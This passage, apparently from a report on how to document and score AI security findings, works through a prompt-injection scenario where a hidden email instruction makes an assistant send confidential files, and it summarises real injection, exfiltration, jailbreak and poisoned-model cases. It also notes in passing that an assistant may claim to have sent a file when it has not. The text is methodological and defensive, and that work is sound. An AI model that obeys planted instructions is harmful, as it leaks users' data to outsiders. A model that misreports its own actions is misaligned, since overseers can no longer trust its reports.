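| NIST taxonomy | Goals, knowledge and capabilities | Privacy compromise; no knowledge of the model; control of text it reads | The product's permissions |

Small changes to the scenario show how little these labels overlap. If an employee types the instruction directly to reach a colleague's files, the effect is still a leak, but the ATLAS technique becomes direct injection, and filtering incoming mail no longer helps. If the outsider's email makes the assistant delete files instead of sending them, the first three ATLAS steps stay the same but the attacker's goal changes. If a harmless newsletter triggers the leak, there is no attacker, so an ATLAS technique would be misleading, but AVID's effect view could still describe the result.

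Matching labels by their wording is also risky. In the AVID taxonomy that Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, "exfiltration" covers model theft and model inversion (reconstructing private training data). MITRE's Exfiltration also covers stealing a company's files. AVID's security categories don't include prompt injection.

OWASP's numbers are worse because their meanings can change between editions. LLM06 meant "sensitive information disclosure" in the 2023 list but means "excessive agency" in the 2025 list. Both descriptions fit the email attack, so a reader with the wrong edition would probably not notice the mistake.

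AVID's lifecycle view is hard to apply consistently. The AVID report on the biased film rating lists the stage as deployment, when people noticed the bias, although the cause was presumably in the training data. A developer would want to know both stages.

ATLAS techniques for the steps and a separate label for the effect should be enough for most readers. Filling in all five rows for every finding would waste a red team's time, and database maintainers can add the others later.

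### Fields for the attack itself

Labels help people find a report, but someone who wants to repeat the attack needs its details. These fields would cover most attacks:

| Field | What to enter | Email example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker's access | What a real attacker would need to see, use or change | Can email an employee; has no account and cannot see the assistant's answers |
| Red team's access | What the testers had | A test account and the assistant's settings |
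| Prerequisites | Conditions that must hold before the attack can work | The assistant reads outside mail, can search files and sends without approval; the employee requests a summary |
| Entry point | Where the attacker's input enters the system | The body of an incoming email |
| Steps | Who does what, in order, and whether the team saw it happen | The five steps above |
| Result | What the attacker wanted and what happened | Wanted: confidential files. Happened: a dummy file reached a test address |

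The two access fields can differ greatly. Testers may read the assistant's system prompt and try fifty versions of the email before one works. An outsider can send the finished email without that access, but might never have found the right wording without it. A report should include both fields, because listing only the testers' access would make the attack look harder than it is, and listing only the outsider's would hide how much help the testers had.

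MITRE lists four techniques for access to a model: access through an API (AML.T0040), access through a product that contains the model (AML.T0047), access through the physical surroundings its sensors record (AML.T0041), and full access to the model itself (AML.T0044). The outsider in the email case doesn't fit any of them well, since the employee is the one using the product. A shared format should add a category for attackers who can only place content where the system will read it.

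Access can also differ between parts of one product. In a case study of Kaspersky's malware detector, the researchers had only black-box access to the model, which ran in the cloud. But the software that prepared files for the model ran on the user's computer, where the researchers could reverse-engineer it. What they learned helped them train a substitute model and build files that fooled the real one. A report that described their access only as "black-box" would omit the local software that made the attack practical.

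A report should describe the attack's prerequisites specifically enough for someone to check them. For example, "the assistant can email outside addresses without approval" is better than "the assistant has excessive permissions" because it describes a setting an administrator can look up rather than a judgement.

### Recognising a malicious model file

The easiest signs of an attack to share are those that identify a malicious file. In 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face that contained malware. When a user loaded one, it opened a connection that let the attacker control the user's computer. Krawczyk and colleagues list the hashes of four of these files, two from each of two repositories. A company can compare them with the hashes of its own downloads, as it would with any other malware.

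An exact hash can identify these model files even though they are damaged. According to MITRE, the attackers seem to have damaged them on purpose, so that the malicious code ran before loading failed. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it relied on loading the whole file, but software can calculate a hash without loading the model. The four published hashes use SHA-1, an old method for which researchers have produced two different files with the same hash. A new report should use SHA-256.

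As with Poison Ivy, an exact hash stops matching once the attacker changes the file. The internet addresses that malicious models contact may stay useful longer, but they can implicate the wrong people. In another case that Krawczyk and colleagues include, the addresses linked to malicious models belonged to a hosting company and to research networks in Sri Lanka and South Korea. One had last appeared in an attack in 2019. A company that blocked such an address years later might cut itself off from a university without stopping an attacker.

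Similarity digests are meant to catch altered copies. TLSH, which comes from malware analysis, slides a five-byte window along a file and counts the byte patterns it finds. The digest records roughly how common each group of patterns is, so a small edit changes only a little of it. Comparing two digests gives a score, where zero means the digests match and higher numbers mean the files are less alike.

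TLSH could probably still match a malicious file after an attacker changed a web address in it. It may work less well on a retrained model, because further training can slightly change nearly every weight, and so change bytes throughout the file, while barely affecting the model's behaviour.

Deep hashing tries to compare the model instead of its bytes. Software first extracts features such as the weights, the architecture or the way the model splits text into pieces. A neural network then turns these features into a short binary code, and its developers train it to give similar models similar codes. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions where they differ:

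| File | Code | Distance from the known malicious model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known malicious model | 10110010 | 0 |
| New file A | 10110110 | 1 |
| New file B | 01101011 | 5 |

If a company investigates anything within a distance of 2, it will check A and ignore B. The choice of limit matters a great deal. With this one, a random code would match about 14% of the time, because 37 of the 256 possible eight-digit codes are within 2 of the known one (1 identical, 8 that differ in one place and 28 that differ in two). The longer codes used in practical systems make accidental matches much rarer, but a network that gives ordinary models similar codes will still raise false alarms.

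A deep hash is also harder to share than an ordinary one. Two companies can compare their hashes only if they use the same network, so the report has to name the network, its version and the distance that counts as a match.

Krawczyk and colleagues think such methods could find previously unseen malicious models that resemble known ones. They don't test this or give error rates for AI models, and the studies they cite come largely from malware analysis and image processing. For now, a match is a good reason to inspect a file but not to delete it automatically.

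### Recognising a malicious prompt

Hashes work even less well for prompts. One collection that Krawczyk and colleagues mention has 70 original jailbreak prompts and 129 paraphrases of them. A company matching exact hashes of the originals would miss every paraphrase that differed by even a comma.

The alternatives are rules, such as blocklists and text patterns, and classifiers. MITRE's advice on guardrails includes both, along with language models that review each input. A text pattern is easy to share and inspect, but an attacker can avoid it with a synonym or another language. A classifier can recognise some attacks by their meaning, but its results depend on its training and the threshold the company sets, so sharing it involves much more than copying a line of text.

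Text patterns also catch innocent messages. Several of MITRE's case studies include the attacker's prompt. A rule that searched for that text would flag an email in which one security analyst sent the case study to another.

False alarms matter more in a real mailbox than in most tests. The Qualifire benchmark, one of the better datasets in the review, has 5,000 samples, 40% of them jailbreaks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. These rates are invented, but the effect is general:

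| | Qualifire benchmark | Company mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 2,000 | 10 |
| Harmless messages | 3,000 | 99,990 |
| Attacks caught | 1,800 | 9 |
| False alarms | 30 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 98% | 0.9% |

The detector performs equally well in both columns, but in the company's mail an analyst would have to read more than a hundred alerts to find one attack. "98% of alerts were correct" is therefore a poor way to describe a shared rule. A report should give the number of attacks the rule missed and the number of harmless messages it flagged, along with the total number of attacks and harmless messages tested.

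Those numbers also depend on the quality of the test data. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat warnings from the security firm HiddenLayer about several public datasets. One has 602,000 samples but no labels, and another is labelled so inconsistently that its "harmless" labels are unreliable. A detector that correctly flagged an attack in the second dataset might be marked as raising a false alarm. The review gives no results for any particular rule or detector, so a recipient should test a shared rule on its own mail before using it to block anything.

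Some useful signs concern how an attacker hides a prompt. Researchers at Pillar Security used invisible characters to hide instructions in the configuration files of AI coding assistants. GitHub responded by adding a warning to files that contain hidden text, which works regardless of the content of the instruction. This sign needs care because some languages and emoji use invisible characters legitimately.

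A rule must also specify which version of the text it checks, because a good rule applied to the wrong version will find nothing. White text may be obvious in an email's underlying code but invisible on the screen, and an instruction inside an image may not exist as text until the assistant reads the image.

### What if the failure leaves no signature?

Some agent failures leave nothing suspicious to search for. For example, if an employee has two colleagues called Anna, the assistant might email a salary file to the wrong one. Nobody has written a malicious prompt, and the log shows an ordinary email to a colleague.

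Attacks can look nearly as normal. In August 2024, Zenity researchers sent an email with false bank details to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's details before making a payment, Copilot presented the false ones as if they came from a reliable document. Copilot had only searched and answered as usual, and the user would have made the payment. The email did contain an instruction, but another attacker could word it differently.

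A report on such a case can still share a description of the behaviour, preferably as conditions that someone can check in a log. For the email attack, these might be:

1. The assistant reads a message from outside the company.
2. It then searches internal files.
3. It sends data to an address that the user did not mention.

A rule based on these conditions would raise a false alarm when an employee says "Send her the contract", because the request mentions no address. The rule would also miss a leak that doesn't involve sending a message. In a 2023 attack on Google's Bard chatbot, the answer contained an image link with the user's conversation hidden in the URL. Displaying the image sent the conversation to a script that the attacker controlled. Because the script was on a domain that Google owned, a list of suspicious domains would probably not have caught it either.

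The rule also needs a time limit. An attacker can tell an assistant to wait for a certain word or a later conversation before acting, a technique that MITRE lists as AML.T0094. A security team that checks each session separately may see the outside message in one and the leak in another, with nothing to connect them.

A reusable test avoids some of these problems because it doesn't have to distinguish an attack from normal activity. To test the email assistant, a developer could put a dummy file in a test account, send the account an email with a hidden instruction, and ask the assistant for a summary. The assistant fails if it sends the file or tries to. The developer could also test for the mistake with the two Annas by adding two contacts with the same first name and checking whether the assistant asks which one the user means.

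MITRE recommends turning confirmed failures into tests of this kind. Cunningham and Dotter describe early code, still awaiting public release in May 2026, that imitates prompt-injection attacks on company chatbots and lets the user choose the model. Such code would let a developer try a known attack on a new product in minutes. However, a developer who blocks only the exact wording used in the test will pass it without making the product much safer, so the test should include several versions of the attack.

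However well a test is worded, it can show the developer that an assistant is vulnerable, but not whether someone has already used the attack to steal a file. To find that out, the security team needs logs and a description of the behaviour, and even those may not be enough for the false bank details. In that case, the report should put "none known" in the field for machine-checkable signs, so that nobody mistakes a clean search for evidence that no attack took place.

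## How should a report show that the attack works?

A screenshot of the email assistant sending a file to a stranger is an "existence proof", as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term. It can be valuable, but it doesn't show how often the attack works. The assistant's behaviour varies from run to run, and the tester may have reported one success and left out forty failures. A person or a program also had to judge that the answer was a success, and both make mistakes.

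Many of a red team's attempts can fail. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the research group FAR.AI tested 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks. It found 63 that worked on Grok 4.5 for more than three-quarters of the requests in at least one dangerous subject. Readers could not tell from screenshots of those 63 how many jailbreaks the team had tried.

### What a success rate leaves out

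An attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal under stated conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that published rates often instead give the share of goals that the attacker reached at least once, however many attempts that took.

In one comparison, one jailbreak method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, and the second had one. Even if each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 independent attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The two percentages are therefore weak evidence of which method is better.

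A rate needs these facts beside it. The entries for the email attack are invented:

| Fact | Entry for the email attack |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | The dummy file reaches the test address |
| Attempts and successes | 60 attempts, 18 successes |
| Independence | The same message each time, with a new session and a reset mailbox |
| Turns and cost allowed | One email and one request for a summary, with no retries |
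| Settings | The recorded configuration, unchanged throughout |
| Grader and its error rate | A script checks the test address; a person read all 60 logs and found no errors |
| Baseline | The same email without the hidden instruction: 0 successes in 60 |

Researchers can define an attack's goal badly. One large jailbreak study that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one in ten of the requests in the study's political activities category. A high success rate on such requests mainly shows that a model answers ordinary questions.

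A baseline shows how much the attack itself contributes. For a jailbreak, the tester should send the plain request as many times as the disguised one. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each plain request from a small Llama 2 model at a high temperature, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different graders, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a tester who skipped the baseline could easily credit the jailbreak with successes that repeated sampling alone would have produced.

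The number of attempts allowed can change which attack looks stronger. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two methods on the Vicuna model. Rewriting the request scored 64% with up to 25 answers per request, while a nested fictional story scored 32% with one. When both were allowed up to five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and the story rose to 66%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

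### The email attack in 60 trials

With 18 successes in 60 attempts, the success rate is:

p = 18 ÷ 60 = 30%

Sixty trials can't determine the true rate exactly. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. When p is 0.3 and n is 60, the interval runs from 19.9% to 42.5%. If the team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. Three successes in ten trials would also give a rate of 30%, but the interval would run from about 11% to 60%.

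The interval accounts only for chance, not for grading mistakes or later changes to the model by its provider. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rate from one session may not be reproducible, so it is worth running a second set of trials on another day.

An outsider can send more than one email. If the attempts are independent and each has probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

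1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For five attempts at 30%, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The ends of the interval give 67% and 94%.

This calculation fails if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the attack always works on 30% of mailboxes, perhaps because of how their owners have set up the assistant, and never works on the rest. An outsider who emails the same person five times still has only a 30% chance. A team that used a different mailbox for each trial could get 18 successes in 60 whether or not repeated attempts on one mailbox are independent, so the report should state whether the trials repeated one set-up or covered many.

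Testing many versions of a message and reporting the best result can also overstate how well the attack works. Suppose a team writes 50 versions of the email, each with a true success rate of 10%, and tries each one five times. There is about a 99% chance that at least one version will work two or more times, giving it an observed success rate of 40% or higher. The team should therefore pick a version, stop changing it, and count only the attempts made after that.

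### How often are graders wrong?

A script can check whether a file reached an address. It is much harder to judge whether a model's answer to a harmful request would help anyone carry it out, and researchers usually leave this to an automated grader.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues show how much the measured success rate depends on the grader. One attack they tested translated each request into a language that is rare in training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A grader that only looked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the cases as successes. A language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were counted 2.7%. They then read 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The 96.0% figure is clearly far too high, though 2.7% may be too low, because they did not check the second grader against independent human labels.

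Graders built for the task also disagree. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several graders with human labels on 596 answers. A specially trained classifier found 97.4% of the real successes, but only 83.5% of the answers it flagged were real successes. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the real successes. For every 100 real successes, the classifier would flag about 117 answers and the strictest chat model six or seven.

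*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six graders on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set as successes, and 3.9% in the other. The designers of JADES also built the first set, which may have helped it, but it did best on both. Overall accuracy hid large errors in weaker graders. On the second set, the JailbreakBench grader matched the human labels 85.5% of the time, yet about 35% of the successes it reported were false.

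The effect of these errors on a success rate follows from a simple formula:

measured rate = (c × true rate) + (w × (1 − true rate))

Here c is the share of real successes that the grader catches, and w is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose c is 90% and w is 5%. If the true success rate is 30%, the measured rate will average 30.5%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate will average about 5.9%, and most of the counted successes will actually be failures.

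This problem gets worse when a tester makes many attempts at each request. If the same grader checks 100 failed answers to one request, and its errors are independent, it will almost certainly mark at least one as a success. A tester who counts a request as broken after any success would then report a success rate of nearly 100% for an attack that never works.

A grader's error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the grader is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A report should therefore give the grader's false positive and false negative rates, along with the model and attack they were measured on.

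A small human check of the results is often feasible. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, describes a check of 100 randomly chosen test runs. The reviewers saw the task, the logs, the final answer and any files the agent had made, but not the automated grader's verdict. They agreed with the grader on 96 runs. In the other four, the grader had reported a success that the reviewers rejected.

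### Judging flaw reports at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise that tested what happens when a developer asks outsiders for statistical evidence. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and prepared 200 reports over two days. A panel of people responsible for OLMo's safety programme asked whether each flaw mattered, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation. The panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool.

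The organisers' software recorded every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide their failed attempts. This was useful because spot checks found several reports whose claims did not match their own data. But participants couldn't label each answer as, for example, safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. The automated scores confused people more than they helped. McGregor and colleagues consider a labelling tool the most powerful addition they could make.

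The main problem was that participants and judges expected different evidence. In ordinary security work, one working exploit proves that a vulnerability exists. The judges wanted proof of a systematic failure and sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because a report showed a single example of a known failure.

On the first day, the panel introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 prize for systematic evidence. The small prize kept people interested but also brought in many individual jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying for them. One security engineer was frustrated first by the rejections and then by the new rule. After several conversations with the panel, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures and won $2,350.

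The panel also discovered that the system was easier to attack than intended. When OLMo's safety filter detected a harmful prompt, it sent the prompt back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which OLMo could ignore, rather than refusing directly. Participants could not see this set-up, so some of them were partly measuring a configuration mistake. This is another reason to record the settings with the rate.

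The organisers had only three months to prepare, and they relied heavily on talking to participants in person. They say the event would not have succeeded without this help. A web form can't offer the same support, so it needs to show people an example of good evidence before they start.

### Evidence that lets others repeat the test

A careful description may still leave out something that matters. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published jailbreaks and tested each under conditions as close as possible to the original. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average, with individual results ranging from 16 points lower to 20 points higher. The average makes the match look slightly closer than it was, because the team made an extra round of repairs only to attacks that had fallen more than ten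 points short.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For one complicated attack, the difference was 48.6 percentage points. The code mostly supplied small choices that the papers had left out, such as default settings. So a developer who rebuilt an attack from a written description and saw it fail might have tested a weaker version.

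A red team should attach:

- Transcripts of every attempt, including the failures.
- Tool logs that show what the system did and when. An assistant may claim to have sent a file when it has not, or leave out that it did.
- Random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices, if the system lets testers set them. Reusing one seed may produce the same answer 60 times, which is one trial copied 60 times.
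- Test code, including the part that resets the mailbox and any instructions for the grader.

Even with all of this, a second team should expect a similar success rate, not identical text.

Some of this evidence will contain personal data or a working attack. The report can cite such evidence without including it by giving a short description, the number of records, the archive's SHA-256 hash, and the name of whoever keeps it. An entry could read "60 transcripts with tool logs; kept by the red team; available to the developer on request", followed by the hash. The hash would reveal later changes to the archive, but it doesn't prove that the transcripts are genuine or complete. FAR.AI did something similar, publishing shortened transcripts and giving the full ones privately to the affected companies.

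### Testing again after a fix

Suppose the developer changes the assistant, and the red team repeats the same 60 trials without a single success. If the true rate were still 30%, this result would be practically impossible, so the change has clearly helped. But the true rate may not be zero. The highest rate that remains plausible after n failures in a row, using a one-sided 95% bound, is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

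For 60 failures, the upper bound is about 4.9%. At that rate, an outsider who emailed 1,000 employees could expect about 49 leaks. To bring the bound below 1%, the team would need 299 failures in a row. The report should say how the bound was calculated, because a two-sided Wilson interval for the same 60 failures would reach 6.0%.

Timm and colleagues report zeros similarly. They found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they give the cost of finding one as "more than" a certain amount instead of calling the models secure.

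Grader errors matter most at this stage. If a fix works perfectly but the grader wrongly marks 5% of failed attacks as successes, the team will see about three successes in 60 attempts. The team should read the log of each apparent success before telling the developer that the fix has failed.

A result of zero can also mean that the test has stopped working. For instance, a new spam filter might have blocked the email before the assistant could read it, so the log should show that the assistant opened the message. If the old version is still available, rerunning the attack on it will show whether the test can still detect a success. The bound applies only to the message tested, not to reworded versions.

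### First alerts and confirmed findings

This evidence takes time to gather, and outside reporters have the least time. Someone with an ordinary customer account may have to run 60 trials by hand, and the provider may block the account halfway through. If the assistant is already leaking real files, employees remain exposed while the reporter collects better statistics.

One successful example is sometimes enough. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), which proposed the process that the DEF CON exercise tried out, distinguishes expected failures from those that are unacceptable even once. A spam filter that misses one email has made an expected mistake, and reporting it helps little. An assistant that sends confidential files to a stranger has surely failed unacceptably, although a single example would have earned at most $50 under the DEF CON panel's rules.

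Cattell and colleagues also worry that companies could reject valid reports on statistical grounds that outsiders cannot check. A shared format should therefore accept an early warning without a success rate, but label it clearly so that nobody mistakes it for a measured result:

| | First alert | Confirmed finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Product, access route and time | Full configuration |
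| Evidence | One complete transcript or log | Every attempt, with the test code |
| Attempts | Number tried, or `unknown` | Successes, attempts and interval |
| Grader | The reporter's judgement, with a reason | Named grader and both error rates |
| Baseline | Optional | Required |
| Repeated by | Nobody yet | Someone who did not design the attack |

Someone other than the reporter can turn an alert into a confirmed finding. A developer knows the settings and can usually run 60 trials far more cheaply than a customer can. The result can go into a linked record, so the alert keeps its identifier and the reporter keeps the credit.

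A developer who could not reproduce an attack should likewise give the number of attempts, the settings and the grader. Five failures are not enough to close the report, because an attack that works 30% of the time has about a 17% chance of failing five times in a row.

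## How should a report state severity?

A severity rating helps a recipient decide which finding to deal with first. A developer with 200 open reports cannot investigate them all at once, and a label such as "High" or a score such as 8.5 puts them in a rough order. But a single rating usually merges four quantities that can differ widely for the same finding:

| Quantity | Meaning | In the email case |
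| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical impact | What the attack makes the system do or reveal | Confidential files leave the company |
| Ease of attack | The access, skill and effort an attacker needs | One email, once someone has found wording that works |
| Likelihood in use | How often real attackers will try it and succeed | Unknown, since nobody has seen it used |
| Harm in a deployment | Who suffers, and how badly | Severe for a law firm, slight for a company whose files are already public |

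An attack success rate helps estimate likelihood, but it doesn't show how many outsiders will try the attack. Technical impact is also a poor guide to a company's losses. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) gives the example of model inversion, which reconstructs private training data. The technical impact is a privacy breach, but the company's losses come from fines and a damaged reputation.

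### The email attack in CVSS 4.0

The usual severity score for ordinary software comes from CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Version 4.0 has four groups of metrics:

- Base: how hard the attack is and what it does to the system.
- Threat: whether attackers are using it, or whether working attack code exists.
- Environmental: how the score should change for one organisation's settings and needs.
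- Supplemental: extra facts, such as whether someone could automate the attack. These don't affect the score.

A rater chooses a value for each metric. The CVSS calculator then matches these values to a group of similar combinations, as OWASP explains in an early version of its own scoring system. Experts have given each group a score, and the calculator lowers that score slightly if the finding is less severe than the worst case in the group.

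These are reasonable base values for the email attack:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Network | The outsider can send the email from anywhere |
| Attack complexity | Low | The email doesn't have to get past a special defence |
| Attack requirements | None | Debatable, because the attack often fails |
| Privileges required | None | The outsider has no account |
| User interaction | Passive | The employee only requests a summary, which is normal use |
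| Confidentiality | High | The outsider receives confidential files |
| Integrity | None | The attack changes no files |
| Availability | None | The assistant keeps working |
| Effects on other systems (three metrics) | None | The rater counts the file store as part of the assistant |

The result is 7.1, at the lower end of High (7.0 to 8.9). The report should include the values as well as the score, in the standard short form:

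`CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:H/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`

Attack Requirements is the hardest metric to set for a probabilistic attack. The CVSS specification lets raters choose "Present" if an attacker may have to launch the attack several times. That value fits a message that works in 18 of 60 attempts, and choosing it lowers the score to 6.0, or Medium. But the metric has only two values, so an attack that works three times in ten would get the same value as one that works three times in a thousand. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* calls for evaluation methods that reflect this randomness.

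User interaction is also debatable. If a rater decides that asking for a summary is too ordinary to count, the score rises to 8.7. The CVE record for EchoLeak, the real version of this attack, lists no user interaction, even though the user had to ask the assistant something, and a score of 9.3 under the older CVSS 3.1. Two careful raters who agree on the facts could therefore give the email attack anything from 6.0 to 8.7.

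A bigger problem with CVSS, which CVE shares, is that it mainly measures damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot give instructions for a weapon, a strict rater would enter "None" for every impact, and the score would be 0.0. A biased answer would also get 0.0. CVSS's environmental metrics can account for physical injury, which would help with a robot that hits someone but not with abusive text or discrimination.

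### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS base score and adds points for features of an AI agent that could make an attack worse. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. The formulas are:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

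AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ten features of the agent, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. These are plausible values for the email assistant:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends messages without approval |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can read and send, but has no control over servers or databases |
| Natural language | 1 | Ordinary text determines which tools it uses |
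| Context | 0.5 | It acts on mail and files only |
| Unpredictability | 1 | The same message sometimes works and sometimes fails |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Logs show its actions but not its reasons |
| Memory | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Changing identity | 0 | It always acts for the same employee |
| Other agents | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It cannot change its own tools or instructions |
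| Total | 5 | |

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are using the attack, 0.97 if someone has shown that it works, and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong, tested ones. With a working demonstration and no defences:

uplift = (10 − 7.1) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.41

AIVSS = (7.1 + 1.41) × 1 = 8.5

So the email attack is still High, but now near the top of the band.

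The mitigation factor has a very large effect on the score. A finding with strong defences can score at most 6.7, so it can never be High. Suppose the developer makes employees approve every message, which reduces autonomy to 0. That change alone lowers the score only from 8.5 to 8.2, but if the rater also counts approval as a strong defence, the score falls to 5.5. OWASP calls the 0.67 multiplier provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their defences work.

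CVSS can give a lower score to an attack that often fails, whereas AIVSS gives a higher score to an agent whose behaviour varies. Both rules make some sense, because an unreliable attack is less useful to an attacker but an unpredictable agent is harder to defend. However, all ten of OWASP's worked examples for AIVSS set the CVSS attack requirements to "None", so their scores include the increase for unpredictability but never the reduction for an unreliable attack.

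AIVSS doesn't solve the problem of harmful content either. Under its formula, a jailbreak that has a CVSS score of 0 would score 4.9 on the email assistant, whether the assistant wrote a mild insult or instructions for a weapon, because all 4.9 points would come from the assistant's design.

The scoring method has changed substantially between versions. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplied the result by the threat multiplier. Its factors included goal-driven planning in place of natural language. If planning is rated 0.5, the email attack scores 5.6 under version 0.5 and 8.5 under version 0.8. OWASP's own example of an agent misusing its tools rose from 8.7 to 9.9 with the same CVSS score. An AIVSS score is therefore almost useless without a version number, but OWASP's file format for version 0.8 has no field for the scoring version, though it has fields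 for the rater and the date.

### How much control does the attacker gain?

Pispa and Halunen (2024), in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, propose a seven-level scale based on how far the system departs from its intended behaviour and how well the attacker can direct it:

| Level | What the AI system does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Works correctly, or other controls correct any change |
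| 2 | Works as intended but less well, for example more slowly |
| 3 | Does nothing or becomes unavailable |
| 4 | Takes unintended actions within its normal limits, which the attacker cannot direct |
| 5 | Takes unintended actions within its normal limits, which the attacker directs |
| 6 | Takes unintended actions outside those limits, which the attacker cannot direct |
| 7 | Takes unintended actions outside those limits, which the attacker directs |

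The email attack is probably level 5, because the outsider directs the assistant to use tools it normally has. The level describes how much control the attacker has, which CVSS does not capture. For example, an attacker who can make a car brake on command has more control than one who can only make it swerve at random, even if both attacks are equally easy.

Pispa and Halunen make clear that the level is not a severity rating. Disabling a car's collision avoidance is only level 3, but it is far more likely to kill someone than controlling the car's entertainment system, which can be level 7. The scale also works badly for theft, because a model may behave correctly throughout while someone copies its weights through ordinary queries, which suggests level 1.

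A report that uses the scale should include the level's description along with its number, because Pispa and Halunen number the levels inconsistently. They write that the scale starts at zero but number the list from one. They call an attack that makes cars misread stop signs level 3, although their description of it matches level 4 in the list.

### Severity categories for AI bug reports

Developers can also publish their own categories. Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity guide so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss impact in the same terms. The table has a selection from the guide as it stood in November 2024:

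| Finding | Severity |
| --- | --- |
| Prompt injection that steals another user's data or acts on that user's behalf | Critical with no user interaction, Important with some |
| Prompt injection that only changes the output | No security rating; Microsoft assesses it separately as a content issue |
| Poisoned model | Critical if it affects other users, Low if it affects only the attacker |
| Copied model | Critical if the model is confidential, Important if general, Low if public |
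| Reconstructed training data | Important if the data is confidential, Moderate if general, Low if public |
| Extracted system prompt | Out of scope |

These categories are quicker to use than a formula, and they take account of what the attacker obtains. Copying a confidential model is rated Critical here, but could be level 1 on Pispa and Halunen's scale. The email attack would be Critical or Important, depending on whether asking for a summary counts as user interaction.

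The guide reflects one company's priorities, however. Microsoft classes an extracted system prompt as "out of scope", meaning it won't treat it as a vulnerability, but another company may keep confidential business rules in its prompt. Assessing content issues separately is sensible, since different specialists may need to handle them, but a dangerous jailbreak could then reach a shared database with no severity rating. A report should therefore name the company whose categories it uses.

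### Do raters agree?

Severity ratings for ordinary software vulnerabilities can be inconsistent. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they applied some metrics inconsistently, even to very common types of vulnerability. When 59 of them later rated the same vulnerabilities again, 68% gave different severity ratings. Most participants knew about the problems with CVSS but still found it useful.

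There is less evidence on how consistently people score AI findings, and OWASP reports no test in which people independently scored the same finding. Versions 0.5 and 0.8 of its scoring system do allow a small comparison, since both score nearly the same tool-misuse scenario. The "other agents" factor rose from 0 to 1, the full range of the scale, and the scores for changing identity and self-modification also rose. If the system's designers can change a factor that much, outside raters will probably disagree too.

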